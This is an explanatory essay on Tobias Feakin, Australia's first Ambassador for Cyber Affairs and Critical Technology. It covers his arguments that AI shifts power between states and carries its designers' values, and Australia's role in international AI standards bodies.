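# Tobias Feakin on critical technology diplomacy and artificial intelligence

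## Who is Tobias Feakin, and why did he treat AI as a matter of foreign policy?

Tobias Feakin is an English-born security researcher who served as Australia's first Ambassador for Cyber Affairs. He took up the post in January 2017, and in late 2019 the government expanded it to include artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies. He represented Australia on these subjects worldwide, rather than in one foreign capital as an ordinary ambassador does, and dealt with companies as well as governments. He has argued that AI belongs to foreign policy because it shifts power between states and because technologies reflect the values of the people who design them.

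### From think tanks to the ambassador's post

Feakin has a doctorate in international politics and security studies from the University of Bradford. From 2007 to 2012 he directed work on national security and resilience at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He then ran the national security programmes of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) until 2016, according to Aspen Digital's profile *Tobias Feakin*. At ASPI he founded the International Cyber Policy Centre, and he sat on the expert panel that helped the government prepare its 2016 Cyber Security Strategy. iTnews, in *Meet Australia's first 'cyber ambassador'*, called him one of the key architects of the $230 million strategy, which created the post of cyber ambassador that he later filled.

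According to the Australian Foreign Minister's official announcement, *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs* (2016), the ambassador would lead the country's international effort on cyber threats, help neighbouring countries with their cyber security and argue against state censorship of the internet. The announcement did not mention AI. Feakin described much the same job in an early interview with Rohaidi and Bhattacharya, *Meet Australia's Ambassador for Cyber Affairs*. He talked about publicly naming the states behind cyberattacks, as Australia had done when it blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware, and about helping Papua New Guinea build a cyber security operations centre.

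By 2021 he was describing a much wider remit. On 7 September he told the British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that the cyber incidents had continued, but that a whole family of digital technologies had also matured faster than he expected after some twenty years of studying the field (*Tech and the future of UK foreign policy*, 2021). The wider remit meant that he could "drink from multiple fire hoses". He had to choose which technologies to work on and at what stage of their development, whether to put industry or governments first, and which of many international bodies deserved his staff's time.

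Biographies usually date his departure to 2023, but Feakin wrote on LinkedIn that he had finished at the end of 2022, as iTnews reported in *Australia's first cyber ambassador moves on*. In 2023 he launched Protostar Strategy, a firm that advises senior leaders on geopolitics and technology. *Navigating the New Geopolitics of Tech* (Feakin, 2024) offers companies guidance on the same subject. He therefore has a commercial interest in the subject seeming urgent. But he made his main argument before he founded the firm, while he was an official and had a different reason to be careful about what he said, because he was speaking for a government.

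### The argument about power

Australian officials call a technology critical if it can greatly enhance or endanger the country's prosperity, social cohesion or security. The *International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy* (2021) of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) lists AI, 5G, quantum computing and synthetic biology among its examples. One ambassador can cover such different technologies because the definition depends on their importance to the country, not their technical type. Technology diplomacy is diplomatic work on the design, governance and use of these technologies. Diplomats also do this work with companies because, as Feakin said in October 2019 at CyberCon, a cyber security conference in Melbourne, the big technology firms often had "the same kind of sway as states themselves".

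That speech, which ZDNet reported under the headline *AI to 'fundamentally shift' global balance of power*, already contained most of his case. He began with economics, saying that the nations at the forefront of AI would also be at the forefront of this century's economy. Two years later, he put more weight on power when he spoke to the British committee. He said that countries were investing money and people in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. These technologies would shape economies, security structures and how societies work over the coming century, so the leading countries would "have power gravitate towards them".

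There is a gap between those two steps, since a country can be rich without being especially powerful. Andrew Shearer, speaking as Australia's Director-General of National Intelligence, connected them in a conversation published in the Office of National Intelligence's *ASPI - Sydney Dialogue*. He argued that technology is at the centre of the struggle between states because it produces power in all the other fields in which they compete, whether diplomatic, economic or military. On this view, AI is more an input to everything a state does abroad than a valuable export.

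Feakin warned at CyberCon that if Australia was not promoting its interests now, "then we will be shaped by everything that's to come". He wanted Australia to influence both the technologies themselves and the laws and institutions that govern how the world absorbs them. Even a country with no leading AI company can hope for some say in those laws and institutions.

This last step is the weakest, because if power does move to the leading countries, it is not obvious why they would accept rules that a country of Australia's size had helped to write. Feakin's answer, so far as he gave one, was to act early and with others. He told the British MPs that the balance between authoritarian and democratic uses of technology was still open, but that keeping it open was "a bit of a race against time". He said governments like Australia's had to work on it with one another and with the heads of technology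 firms. That is a reason to try, but it does not show that the effort will succeed.

Marise Payne, then foreign minister, gave the government's version in her April 2021 speech, *Launch of the International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy*. She warned that if Australia did not shape its own future, "others will most certainly try and shape it for us". The words are Payne's, but they closely resemble Feakin's line at CyberCon, and she credited him and DFAT with leading the work on the strategy.

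### 5G as the first case

Feakin's example was Australia's earlier decision to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G mobile networks. At CyberCon, without naming China, he called the 5G issue "the first of many different technology issues" on which Australia would need to be ready early. He had explained the reasoning that March at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, in a discussion that the Australian Foreign Minister published as *The Lowy Institute International Cyber Engagement Q and A* (2019).

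Feakin argued that driverless cars and every other connected device would come to depend on 5G, so a country choosing a supplier was choosing basic infrastructure. Australia had concluded that it could not protect such a network by walling off the sensitive parts and managing the risk in the rest. It therefore had to decide whether to trust the supplier at all, which depended on whom the company was linked to and the policies of its home government. Both Feakin and Payne insisted that the decision was not aimed at any particular firm. Feakin responded to the objection that Chinese equipment was cheaper by saying that the cost evened out over the life of the network once a buyer counted the value of assurance.

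The 5G example supports his case, because Australia made no equipment of this kind but still had a real decision to make. Other governments often asked him how Australia had reached that decision. Michael Fullilove, who chaired the discussion, recalled that former prime minister Malcolm Turnbull had counted four companies able to supply 5G, two European and two Chinese. Australia could refuse the Chinese companies and still buy a good network from the European ones. The example applies less well to AI, because buyers of the most advanced AI have fewer countries to choose from and so have less leverage when they refuse a supplier.

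### Inventing AI or using it

Feakin was not consistent about what puts a country in front. At CyberCon he spoke of being at the forefront of AI "and the way that it works", which sounds like invention. In his signed introduction to the 2021 Strategy, he wrote that the advantage goes to countries that can "harness" innovation and manage its risks. According to the government text a few pages later, critical technologies favour "early adopters". The difference matters because Australia has already lost most of the contest if invention decides it, but a rich, well-educated, mid-sized country might do well in a race to adopt AI widely.

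Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and China had 15 per cent. Segal names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers, but not Australia. The powers he names hope to gain an edge in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, and they hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it.

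Segal doubts that this hope will be realized. If the best models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI speeds up the making of better AI, the gap between leaders and followers could widen until the followers can never close it. He leaves the outcome open. His figures show who builds the models, but he doesn't measure how much a country gains by adopting AI made by others, so whether building the models is what matters remains unclear.

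"Advantage" can mean a better life at home or power over other countries. A country can become richer and healthier with AI that it buys from abroad, and wide adoption may well be enough for that. Power over other countries is different, because whoever supplies the models can also withhold them. Segal expects that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or online content moderation. The first step of Feakin's argument therefore holds for both meanings, but the second, that power moves to those in the lead, fits the makers of AI far better than its users. For Australia, this makes the call to help write the rules more urgent but also harder to act on.

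The power may not even go to countries. Segal puts private investment in AI in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He also describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the armed forces were still using its model. He judges that in China the Communist Party is clearly in command. Feakin had recognised in 2019 how much influence the companies had, but in his account of shifting power the winners are still nations.

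Australian ministers now make Feakin's argument themselves. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister for technology, said in September 2026 that he opposed leaving AI's guardrails to either the companies or the superpowers, as Xinhua reported in *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). On 24 November, Foreign Minister Penny Wong told the Senate that Australia had helped shape the international order on nuclear non-proliferation and online safety, and intended to do the same with AI. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, answered her in Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* (2026): "you can't shape a technology you can't operate". He pointed to a single fault at Microsoft that had just disrupted the federal police, the domestic intelligence agency and health services, and to large Australian firms sending technology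 jobs abroad. Ralston speaks for technology workers and has their jobs in mind, but he identifies a condition for Feakin's third step that Feakin tended to pass over, which is that a country needs skilled people at home before its diplomats have much to bargain with.

### How the post worked

The 2021 Strategy was the plan for the wider role, and it replaced a 2017 document that covered only cyber affairs. DFAT organised its fifteen chapters under the pillars of values, security and prosperity, and attached an action plan. In his introduction, Feakin reported that his team had met more than 100 experts from over 70 organisations and called for public submissions. He also warned that some of the trends in the document might soon need new responses.

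On launch day, Wong and Watts (2021), both from the opposition, complained in *Delayed International Cyber Engagement Strategy Leaves Australian Businesses to Their Own Devices* that the strategy had arrived five months late and offered nothing new against ransomware. But Wong, then shadow foreign minister, and Watts agreed that many of the country's strategic challenges were unfolding through critical technology.

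Within the government, Feakin worked mainly through a committee he chaired, the International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Group, which was meant to bring departments together every quarter. He told the British MPs that the departments compared what they were doing at home with what they wanted abroad, agreed which countries mattered most and drew up an action plan for each. He thought it important to have a mix of departments because officials who look at technology only in terms of national security can miss an economic cost, and those who look only at the economics can miss a security risk. A handful of departments came when he started. By 2021 many more did, which he offered, "in an unscientific way", as a sign that the subject had become mainstream.

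Feakin trained the diplomats Australia already had, and had no overseas offices of his own or plans to open any. Before the pandemic, his staff gathered diplomats from a region at one post and ran courses there. The diplomatic academy had taught a cyber affairs curriculum since 2017, and DFAT planned to add critical technology to it. Feakin thought that, with the Strategy as a guide, diplomats could ask sensible questions and send useful reports home without understanding how AI algorithms are programmed. Australia also had specialists in some major capitals, though he admitted he envied the British for the number of cyber diplomats they had paid for.

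Denmark took a different approach, creating a technology ambassador in 2017 with a main office in Silicon Valley, another in Copenhagen and a small one in Beijing. Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, who held the post in 2021 and gave evidence beside Feakin, told the MPs that access to company headquarters had helped Denmark get compromising videos of Afghans who had assisted Danish forces taken off the internet. It had also helped with the country's coronavirus passport app. She worked to a three-year plan with 21 performance indicators. Feakin pointed out, "just as a bit of fun", that his own appointment had come slightly before Denmark's, but his was a cyber security job at the time, while the Danish post was about dealing with technology companies from the start.

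The Danish arrangement gives a small country quick access to a few firms, while the Australian one spreads modest knowledge of technology across many embassies. By 2021 the two were becoming more alike, because Engtoft Larsen was building a network of Danish embassies to cover places such as India and Africa, where she had no office.

The two countries also ran the Cyber and Tech Retreat, a closed meeting of officials, technology executives and academics chaired by both ambassadors. Senior officials from 21 countries attended the first, in San Francisco and Silicon Valley in 2019. The pandemic moved the discussions online in 2020. Feakin used the retreat to learn where the technology was heading before governments had to make policy on it, which was a constant difficulty because one platform might be researching hundreds of applications in a week. Participants could speak frankly because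 the meetings were private, but this also makes the results hard for outsiders to judge. Australia and Denmark later launched a standing network of cyber and technology ambassadors from more than 20 countries, which they announced in DFAT's *Australia and Denmark lead new global tech network*.

### The post since Feakin

In May 2023 Wong, by then foreign minister, named Brendan Dowling as the next ambassador (*Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology*, 2023). Dowling came from the Department of Home Affairs and returned there in August 2025. Hugh Watson then acted in the post for some months, iTnews reported in *Australia's new cyber affairs ambassador sourced from ASD*. In October 2025 Wong appointed Jessica Hunter, who had spent more than 20 years at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

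When Feakin left, he wrote that every like-minded country now had an equivalent of his job. Australia has kept the office. *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the American post was vacant from the start of the second Trump administration until the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady in August 2026, and that the State Department split the bureau attached to it into three in the meantime.

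Feakin told the British MPs that the 2021 Strategy would last three years, which takes it to 2024, and DFAT appears to have let it lapse without a direct successor. *Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology*, DFAT's current account of this work, relies on the 2023–2030 Cyber Security Strategy, and *Multilateral Engagement* cites the same document as the basis of the department's activity in international bodies. The newer strategy is narrower. Most of its six parts are about protecting Australia's own citizens, businesses and infrastructure, and only one is chiefly about the region and the wider world.

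Hunter also works under this plan. When Wong announced Hunter's appointment in *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (2025), she repeated almost word for word the 2021 Strategy's statement that cyber and critical technology affect every part of international relations, and added AI by name as a foreign policy priority. In May 2026 DFAT helped hold a dialogue in Canberra on Australia's role in AI and its influence in the region. The United States Studies Centre reported on the dialogue in *Shaping the future of AI*.

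## How did he connect liberal values with the design of technology?

Feakin argued that people build their values into technology when they design it, so a democracy that stays out of the design may end up living with someone else's values. He made this argument most fully in 2021, while promoting the new Strategy. He relied on it to explain why a government should prefer one kind of system to another. His argument about power explains why a government should care which countries lead in AI, but it is not enough to choose between systems, since a surveillance network can make a country powerful too.

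### The argument

Feakin never set the argument out step by step, but his answers to the British Foreign Affairs Committee supply most of it:

1. The design of a technology makes some uses easy and others hard, including surveillance and political control.
2. Authoritarian governments, democracies and technology companies want different things from the design.
3. Once a system has spread, it is hard to change.
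4. Democracies therefore have to act while engineers are still designing it.

He described the three parties as "almost [a] triangle" and wanted democracies in the middle of it, influencing the values that companies build on. He warned that otherwise other countries would pick up "authoritarianism in a box". He meant a ready-made system for monitoring and controlling a society, which a supplier delivers to a government that likes the idea. He said some of this was happening through international aid.

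In Public Sector Network's *Speaker Spotlight* (2021), an interview before that August's Australian Security Summit, he listed "technology that controls societies rather than enhances" among the threats to national security, alongside cybercrime and hacking. He was most concerned about the threat innovation posed to liberal democratic values. DFAT used this term to mean political, religious and economic freedom, the rule of law, equality regardless of race or gender, and mutual respect.

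There is good evidence that governments want different designs. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, from the think tank where Feakin once worked, describes Chinese prisons in which AI systems monitor inmates' facial expressions and emotions. Such a product has no obvious liberal use. Feakin mostly assumed that systems are hard to change once they have spread, but others have said so explicitly. The Estonian e-Governance Academy quotes a speaker named Weaver, who warned that embedded design decisions "are very hard to undo" and that patching a system later costs much more.

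Feakin's own history of the internet complicates the argument, though. He told the British MPs that its architecture was open, and that in the early 1990s Russian intelligence had not grasped how well it carried democratic voices out of the former Soviet Union. Despite that open design, the Russians then studied how to exploit it for their ends, and other authoritarian governments learned similar lessons. If his account is right, acting before a technology spreads is not enough, and democracies have to keep working on it for as long as people use it.

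Official statements of the idea also blur the difference between how technology is used and how it is designed. At the Strategy's launch Payne, then Australian Foreign Minister, said that technology is not neutral because "it reflects the society in which it is used". That claim is about users and would be true even if every country bought identical machines. Later in the speech she asked industry to ensure that authoritarianism "is not baked in", which concerns designers. The international lawyer Harriet Moynihan covered both when she told the House of Commons that neither technology nor the way it is governed is neutral.

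### How much a design can settle

A city that installs facial recognition is a useful test, although Feakin did not work through this example. Cameras film a street, and software turns each face into a string of numbers and compares it with a watchlist. If the match is close enough, an officer gets an alert. The people who design and buy the system have to make some decisions.

| Decision | What the designer can settle | What the law and the user settle |
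| --- | --- | --- |
| Data kept | The software can delete every unmatched face within seconds | How long police may keep the matches, and whether the city may buy a version that keeps everything |
| Who may search | The software can require a personal login, a case number and a second officer's approval | Which officers get a login, and whose faces go on the watchlist |
| Audit logs | The software can record every search in a file that officers cannot edit | Whether anyone independent reads the file and can punish misuse |
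| Appeal | The software can save the image and the match score so that a person can dispute them | Whether the person ever learns of the match, and whether a court will hear the case |

Deletion is the design feature that most clearly carries a value. Nobody can search a deleted record, so deletion protects people who walked to a protest even if a worse government is in power ten years later. An audit log is close to neutral, because a judge can use it to catch an officer who looked up a former girlfriend and a security ministry can use it to catch an officer who looked up too few dissidents. The effect of an appeal process depends almost entirely on the law.

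The claim that design permits or prevents control is true of some decisions and barely true of others. There is also a practical problem, because a government that wants to track its citizens will not choose a system that deletes their facial data if another supplier sells one that keeps it. Better design in democracies protects the people who live there and gives other buyers an alternative, but it does not take systems that keep the data off the market.

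Feakin later proposed his own test for suppliers. In the McCrary Institute's 2024 podcast *Cybersecurity Diplomacy and Technological Leadership with Australia's Toby Feakin*, he discussed Chinese electric cars and the data they might send back to China. He said a provider would be "fair game" if it could show how it used the data, where the data went and what controls there were on access, but that this kind of transparency did not exist yet. His test covers the top half of the table, but it would not help someone whom the system had wrongly matched.

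### What the Values pillar promises on AI

Under the Values pillar of the 2021 Strategy, DFAT set out eleven actions. Those on human rights apply to the "design, development and use" of critical technologies. The department therefore accepted that a system can violate rights because of how it is built, even if no one misuses it.

DFAT's main example for AI was bias. Developers can build discrimination into algorithms and data sets, and DFAT listed gender, sexual orientation, race, ethnicity, geography, Indigeneity and disability as grounds on which people might face it. DFAT also thought that well-designed AI could reduce discrimination by removing unconscious bias from decisions. Payne said in her speech that surveillance systems can embed discrimination when their training data does not adequately represent some groups.

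In this pillar, DFAT was firmest about ethics. It wanted existing international law, including human rights law, to be the foundation for any ethical principles on technology. It opposed new principles that conflict with that law, even non-binding ones, because they would create confusion about states' existing obligations. A government could, for example, promote a charter that makes social stability an ethical aim of AI, then cite the charter when someone complained about censorship. Australia's own voluntary AI ethics principles were meant to build on human rights.

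Most of the eleven actions are forms of persuasion: supporting, opposing, promoting, advocating and sharing good practice. None obliges an Australian company or agency to design anything differently. DFAT said that Australia might publicly name governments that cut off the internet to silence opposition, and noted that it had already urged Myanmar to lift restrictions in two of its states. But the argument about design requires action before a shutdown happens, when there is not yet a government to name.

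### Technology companies

Companies design most technology, so Feakin's argument depends on what governments can get them to do. He told the British MPs that a company's ethics were sometimes hard to pin down because "it seems to adjust, depending on where the next business opportunity is". He added that this was not true of every company, and that firms working across many countries struggled to keep up with the law in each.

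He favored regulation more than appeals to conscience. He said companies benefit from "clear rules of the road", and that the more mature ones would privately admit they had long been waiting for stronger laws but had not asked for them earlier because it was not in their commercial interest. He pointed to the European Union's data protection law, Australia's online safety rules, and Australia's news media bargaining code, which can require platforms to pay publishers for news. Facebook had set up panels to regulate itself, "to much criticism". He thought companies would love a single global set of rules but were not going to get one.

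This is plausible for a big firm that would rather follow one law than guess what ministers want. It is less plausible where the law would ban a profitable product, and Feakin did not separate the two cases. Payne asked for more in her speech. She appealed to a sense of duty that Feakin had trouble finding, telling business leaders that they had an obligation to reconsider dealing with customers who use technology to oppress people.

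He still saw the companies as partners, because they had most of the expertise. His office had worked with the airline Qantas and Australian banks on cyber security in the region, and had asked big technology firms for their views on UN talks about cyberspace. Conversations with the platforms ranged from "very amicable and collaborative" to "really quite sharp and difficult", particularly over encryption and the media code. He thought it was unrealistic to expect the relationship to always be one or the other.

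By 2024, when he was advising companies, his emphasis had shifted slightly. He told the McCrary Institute's host that governments should set clear outer limits, including the values they expect of a technology, and give developers room to work within them. He also said businesses needed to feel comfortable "in the chaos" of trying new tools. He admitted that governments are not good at getting ahead of advanced technology, although his argument depends on their acting early.

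### The AI risks he names

Feakin gave his fullest list of concerns in his 2025 essay for Aspen Digital, *AI geopolitics beyond the US-China rivalry*. He was worried about mass surveillance, the transfer of sensitive data to foreign firms, and weaknesses in cyber security. He also feared that countries would become so dependent on a foreign AI supplier that the supplier's government could put political pressure on them, and that surveillance and control of online content would spread along with the systems. He favoured open-source AI, but acknowledged that adversaries could exploit it.

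In nearly all of these cases, the AI works as intended and the danger comes from the person or government that controls it. He came close to a different worry only in the 2024 podcast. He recalled telling a Melbourne audience in about 2019 that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, was more than fifty years away. He had more recently said on stage that it was about five years away. He had just watched *Terminator 2*, and joked that killer machines were "always the reference point".

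He also said that developers themselves had "no idea where this journey's ending up". He took this as a reason to hurry rather than slow down, because he thought the states that led the technology would be at the front of this century's power structures: "it is a race and we need to get there first". Apart from the film, the sources consulted contain nothing from him on AI accidents or on people losing control of AI.

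### Objections to a diplomacy of values

Feakin and his department usually paired values with interests, so one might suspect that the values were there to make the interests look better. In the 2021 interview he wanted technology that was "in our interest, and that of our likeminded liberal democratic partners". His account of data sovereignty, the idea that a state should control the data its people produce, makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. He told the podcast's host that he had spent "a disproportionate amount" of his time fighting that language at the UN and elsewhere, but he said "fair enough" of Western governments' routine use of it by 2024.

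A government can have mixed motives and still be right about surveillance. A better test of Australia's values is whether it keeps to them when they are inconvenient, and its encryption law is a hard case. The Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets police and security agencies require communications companies to help them access encrypted messages, in some cases by building a new capability. The law forbids demands that would create a "systemic weakness", and its defenders can say that an elected parliament passed it and can amend it. But it can affect how products are designed, and once a company has built a capability for one government, others can ask for it too. When Feakin brought up encryption in London, he called it part of the "harder-edged national security end" of his dealings with platforms and did not try to reconcile it with the Values pillar. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada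 noted similar unease about the sweeping discretionary powers in Australia's Online Safety Bill.

Democracies also build and export surveillance tools. Clearview AI, an American company, gathered photographs from the internet to make a face-search tool, and some Australian police forces tried it. Ron Deibert, who directs the digital rights research group Citizen Lab, blames a lack of oversight of the technology industry. He calls today's digital ecosystem "invasive by design" in Citizen Lab's *Cyber’s Role in the Rapid Rise of Authoritarianism* (2025). Wright warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms* (2020) that without stronger norms and accountability, societies risked sliding into new forms of government by surveillance.

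Payne answered that AI surveillance can protect a society if it has "the right design and appropriate safeguards". The Clearview case partly supports her view, because in 2021 Australia's privacy commissioner found that the company had broken the law and ordered it to destroy the images it had collected from people in Australia. However, the commissioner, an independent regulator, acted after the product was already in use. This suggests that democracies differ from authoritarian states less in the technology they build than in whether anyone can stop its use.

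Talk of values may also put off the countries that Australia wants to win over. Ford and Clifford (2021) made the most careful version of this objection in *Embracing Difference*, part of a research series that the Australian government supported. They agreed with Feakin that technologies carry values, but argued that this makes a system with liberal values built in a foreign import, just as an AI system trained on Japanese data keeps its Japanese characteristics wherever someone uses it. Words such as "fairness" and "privacy" also mean different things in different places, even among democracies. They noted that the OECD's AI principles and a set issued in Beijing the same year are worded similarly, so agreement on wording may resolve few of these differences.

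They feared that partners would resent values imposed from outside and accuse the West of hypocrisy. They advised offering countries what is useful to them, "not just 'right'", and asking what those countries want from AI before proposing rules for it. A calculating diplomat might talk about prosperity and safety and say little about human rights. They noted that the phrase "human rights" could make officials defensive even in Australian government departments.

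DFAT replied in the Strategy two months later that "we do not seek to impose our values on others". Feakin wrote in his introduction that Australia would work with countries that did not share its views. These statements are hard to reconcile with the promise, on the same page as DFAT's disclaimer, to shape the world's technology in line with Australian values. But Ford and Clifford's approach also has a drawback. A government that buys a surveillance system may disagree with the people who live under it about what is useful, and a diplomat who asks only the government will not hear those people's views.

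## Which international bodies did he expect to shape AI, and what did Australia do in them?

Feakin expected the contest over values in technology to take place largely in standards bodies, where engineers and officials negotiate. He told the British MPs there was a "plethora" of these bodies and named two, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). He was most hopeful about the United Nations, where states had agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace and had agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour in 2015. However, those agreements cover how states behave online and don't address how AI is built.

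Most technical standards are voluntary, but DFAT pointed out in the 2021 Strategy that one can become compulsory when a government writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract. The Strategist's *High time for Australia and India to step up their tech diplomacy* also gives a market reason to follow standards. A product that doesn't meet a recognised standard may not work with other products, or its maker may be unable to show that it meets another country's safety rules. Companies that own patents needed to comply with a standard can also charge others for using them.

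### How a standard gets made

The ITU is a treaty-based United Nations agency. Each member state has one vote, and states usually decide by consensus. Companies can join parts of its work and argue for proposals, but they cannot become full members.

ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are non-governmental. Each country joins through one national standards organisation, such as Standards Australia, and each of these organisations has one vote. They gather experts at home, many of them from companies, and send some abroad to negotiate. ISO and the IEC have run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. In April 2024 it had 38 participating members, including Australia, and 24 observers, according to *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues, 2024).

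In December 2023 the subcommittee published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing an organisation that builds or uses AI. It does not cover how well a particular model performs. The organisation has to assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation.

A project of this kind starts with a proposal, usually from a national body. Under ISO's general rules, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must accept it, and in a committee this large at least five must promise to provide experts. A working group writes the drafts, and members comment on them until the text is ready for all national bodies to vote on. Hogeveen and colleagues say approval requires two-thirds of participating members plus 75 per cent of all members. ISO counts only votes cast, so an abstention does not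 block a text. If the ballot leads to technical changes, a final draft goes to another vote with the same thresholds.

Most of the real choices about a standard come before the ballot. Changing direction late is difficult and costly, so the people who start a project, run the working group or edit the draft have the most influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) calls the work "often mind-numbingly technical" and says it can take from eighteen months to three years or longer. In March 2020, Standards Australia published a roadmap that urged Australians to join its AI committee and help shape the planned AI management standard (Devitt and Copeland, 2022, *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*). The finished standard appeared more than three and a half years later, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

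### Feakin's complaint

Feakin had led an Australian delegation to the ITU, where he worked with British colleagues to oppose some proposals and promote others. He told the Foreign Affairs Committee that he saw "continual mission creep" at the ITU into technologies outside its purpose, with a clear geopolitical slant. In the bodies where industry does most of the work, he said, some countries had "state-owned enterprises in the room as private sector companies", while democracies did not exert much ideological influence over their own firms. He wanted governments like Australia's to be sharper about this and talk to industry more clearly. He did not name China in this answer, though most of the evidence concerns it.

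The strongest evidence for his worry about mission creep is a proposal called New IP. In September 2019 Huawei, supported by the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Unicom, asked the ITU to study a new design for the internet. Critics said the design would give telecommunications operators power to control the flow of data. According to Hogeveen and colleagues, the companies are believed to have chosen the ITU because its Chinese secretary-general tacitly supported them and because China wanted to turn the ITU into a general technology agency.

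The proposal failed. The ITU's study groups put off further discussion until 2022, and other standards bodies agreed that the question belonged to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, which was also unconvinced. Huawei tried again in 2022 without success, although Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the supporters of its proposals, according to The Economist's *China is writing the world's technology rules*. Feakin was right that someone was trying to extend the ITU's role, but the existing members were able to stop it.

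The Strategist reported that Chinese efforts to set ITU standards for facial recognition, a use of AI, drew criticism for straying from technical specifications into policy in an organisation with few experts on human rights or data protection. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* describes how Western governments rallied against such proposals on privacy grounds, but also raises the question of how much influence any corporation, American ones included, should have in a public body.

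Democracies have also helped the ITU expand beyond telecommunications. It set up groups for preliminary research on AI, including one on health and one on farming. The five groups' chairs came from China, Germany, Egypt, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Americans who led or helped lead them included employees of IBM and the tractor maker John Deere. Authors from the EU and the UK contributed the most studies. When member states passed the ITU's first resolution on AI in 2022, they limited it to AI that supports telecommunications and information technology.

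Feakin's description of state involvement was accurate. A state agency represents China in ISO and the IEC, and a ministry represents it in the ITU, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. The American and European systems rely mainly on industry. Barrett (2024) notes in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* that the state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or proposals they submit. But companies do much of the work, and Zhu (2024) describes the system as "state-guided but enterprise-led" in *China's approach to AI standardisation*.

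It is less clear whether this wins China more than its share. Barrett examined more than two decades of records and found that China had become the most active participant across ISO and the IEC. Its leadership posts in their technical committees had increased between five and seventeen times. This mostly matched the growth of its economy and innovation output, while European countries held more places than their innovation would predict. Barrett thought China had not yet captured either body, but that it could. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021), published a month after Feakin's testimony, also judged that Chinese representation was far from disproportionate.

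Counting posts does not show whose ideas ended up in the standards, and Barrett wants the organisations to publish more about votes and proposals. In SC 42, which covers AI, China held five posts running working groups or their secretariats in one term and only one in the next. China's own AI standards committee remains productive. *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025), published by SESEC, a European office that follows standards work in China, reports that one of the committee's working groups had led six published international standards by July 2025. That is considerable influence, but China has one vote in an ISO ballot, the same as Australia.

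Democratic governments have also become more involved in setting standards since Feakin spoke. The European Commission has asked European standards bodies to write the detailed standards for its AI Act, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says it wants international standards to reflect "Australia's values, innovations and expertise". Barrett worries that Western governments could damage the standards system by directing it too much, because its standing depends on argument about technical merit. Feakin wanted governments to coordinate more closely with companies, but he did not say how far they could go before they were doing what he objected to in others.

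### Australia's part in writing standards

DFAT put standards under the Prosperity pillar of the Strategy. It promised that Australia would do more to shape them, so that products work together, suppliers compete, and security is designed in from the start. It also wanted standards bodies to be "free from undue influence, and appropriately focused", a formal version of Feakin's complaint. His signed introduction does not mention standards. The action plan lists four lead agencies for this work, with the industry department first and DFAT last.

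Funding for experts was a problem from the start. The 2020 roadmap asked the government to nominate experts for SC 42 and pay for them to attend the meetings where members make key decisions, but "within existing budgetary means". The industry department later supported Australian experts through its Tech Standards Knowledge Program, which ran from 2023 to 2026.

Hogeveen and colleagues give the clearest picture of how far Australia had got by 2024. They wrote their playbook for Feakin's former employer, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. DFAT paid for it. The idea came from the 2021 Strategy, which the researchers thought stated an ambition that Australia had not yet planned how to meet. They consulted people in Australia and India and found that officials and technologists only partly understood how the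 standards bodies worked.

They called most of Oceania and of South and Southeast Asia "price-takers", meaning countries that receive rules others have decided. Australia took part in SC 42 but ran none of its working groups. Australian authors wrote 0.6 per cent of the studies for the ITU's AI groups between 2018 and 2023, while Singapore's wrote 5.8 per cent. The playbook goes too far when it concludes that no standards body in the Indo-Pacific was promoting its own AI proposals in SC 42, since its own table shows Japan with two leadership posts. Its finding about Australia is sound because it comes from a simple count.

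Singapore has since shown that a small country can do more. Indiplomacy (2026) reported that in April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, and hosted the subcommittee's first full meeting in Southeast Asia, with more than 250 experts. The proposal covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Like Australia, Singapore does not make the leading AI models, but it offered a draft standard for a problem that buyers everywhere have, which is close to what Feakin had hoped Australia would do.

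### The OECD Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

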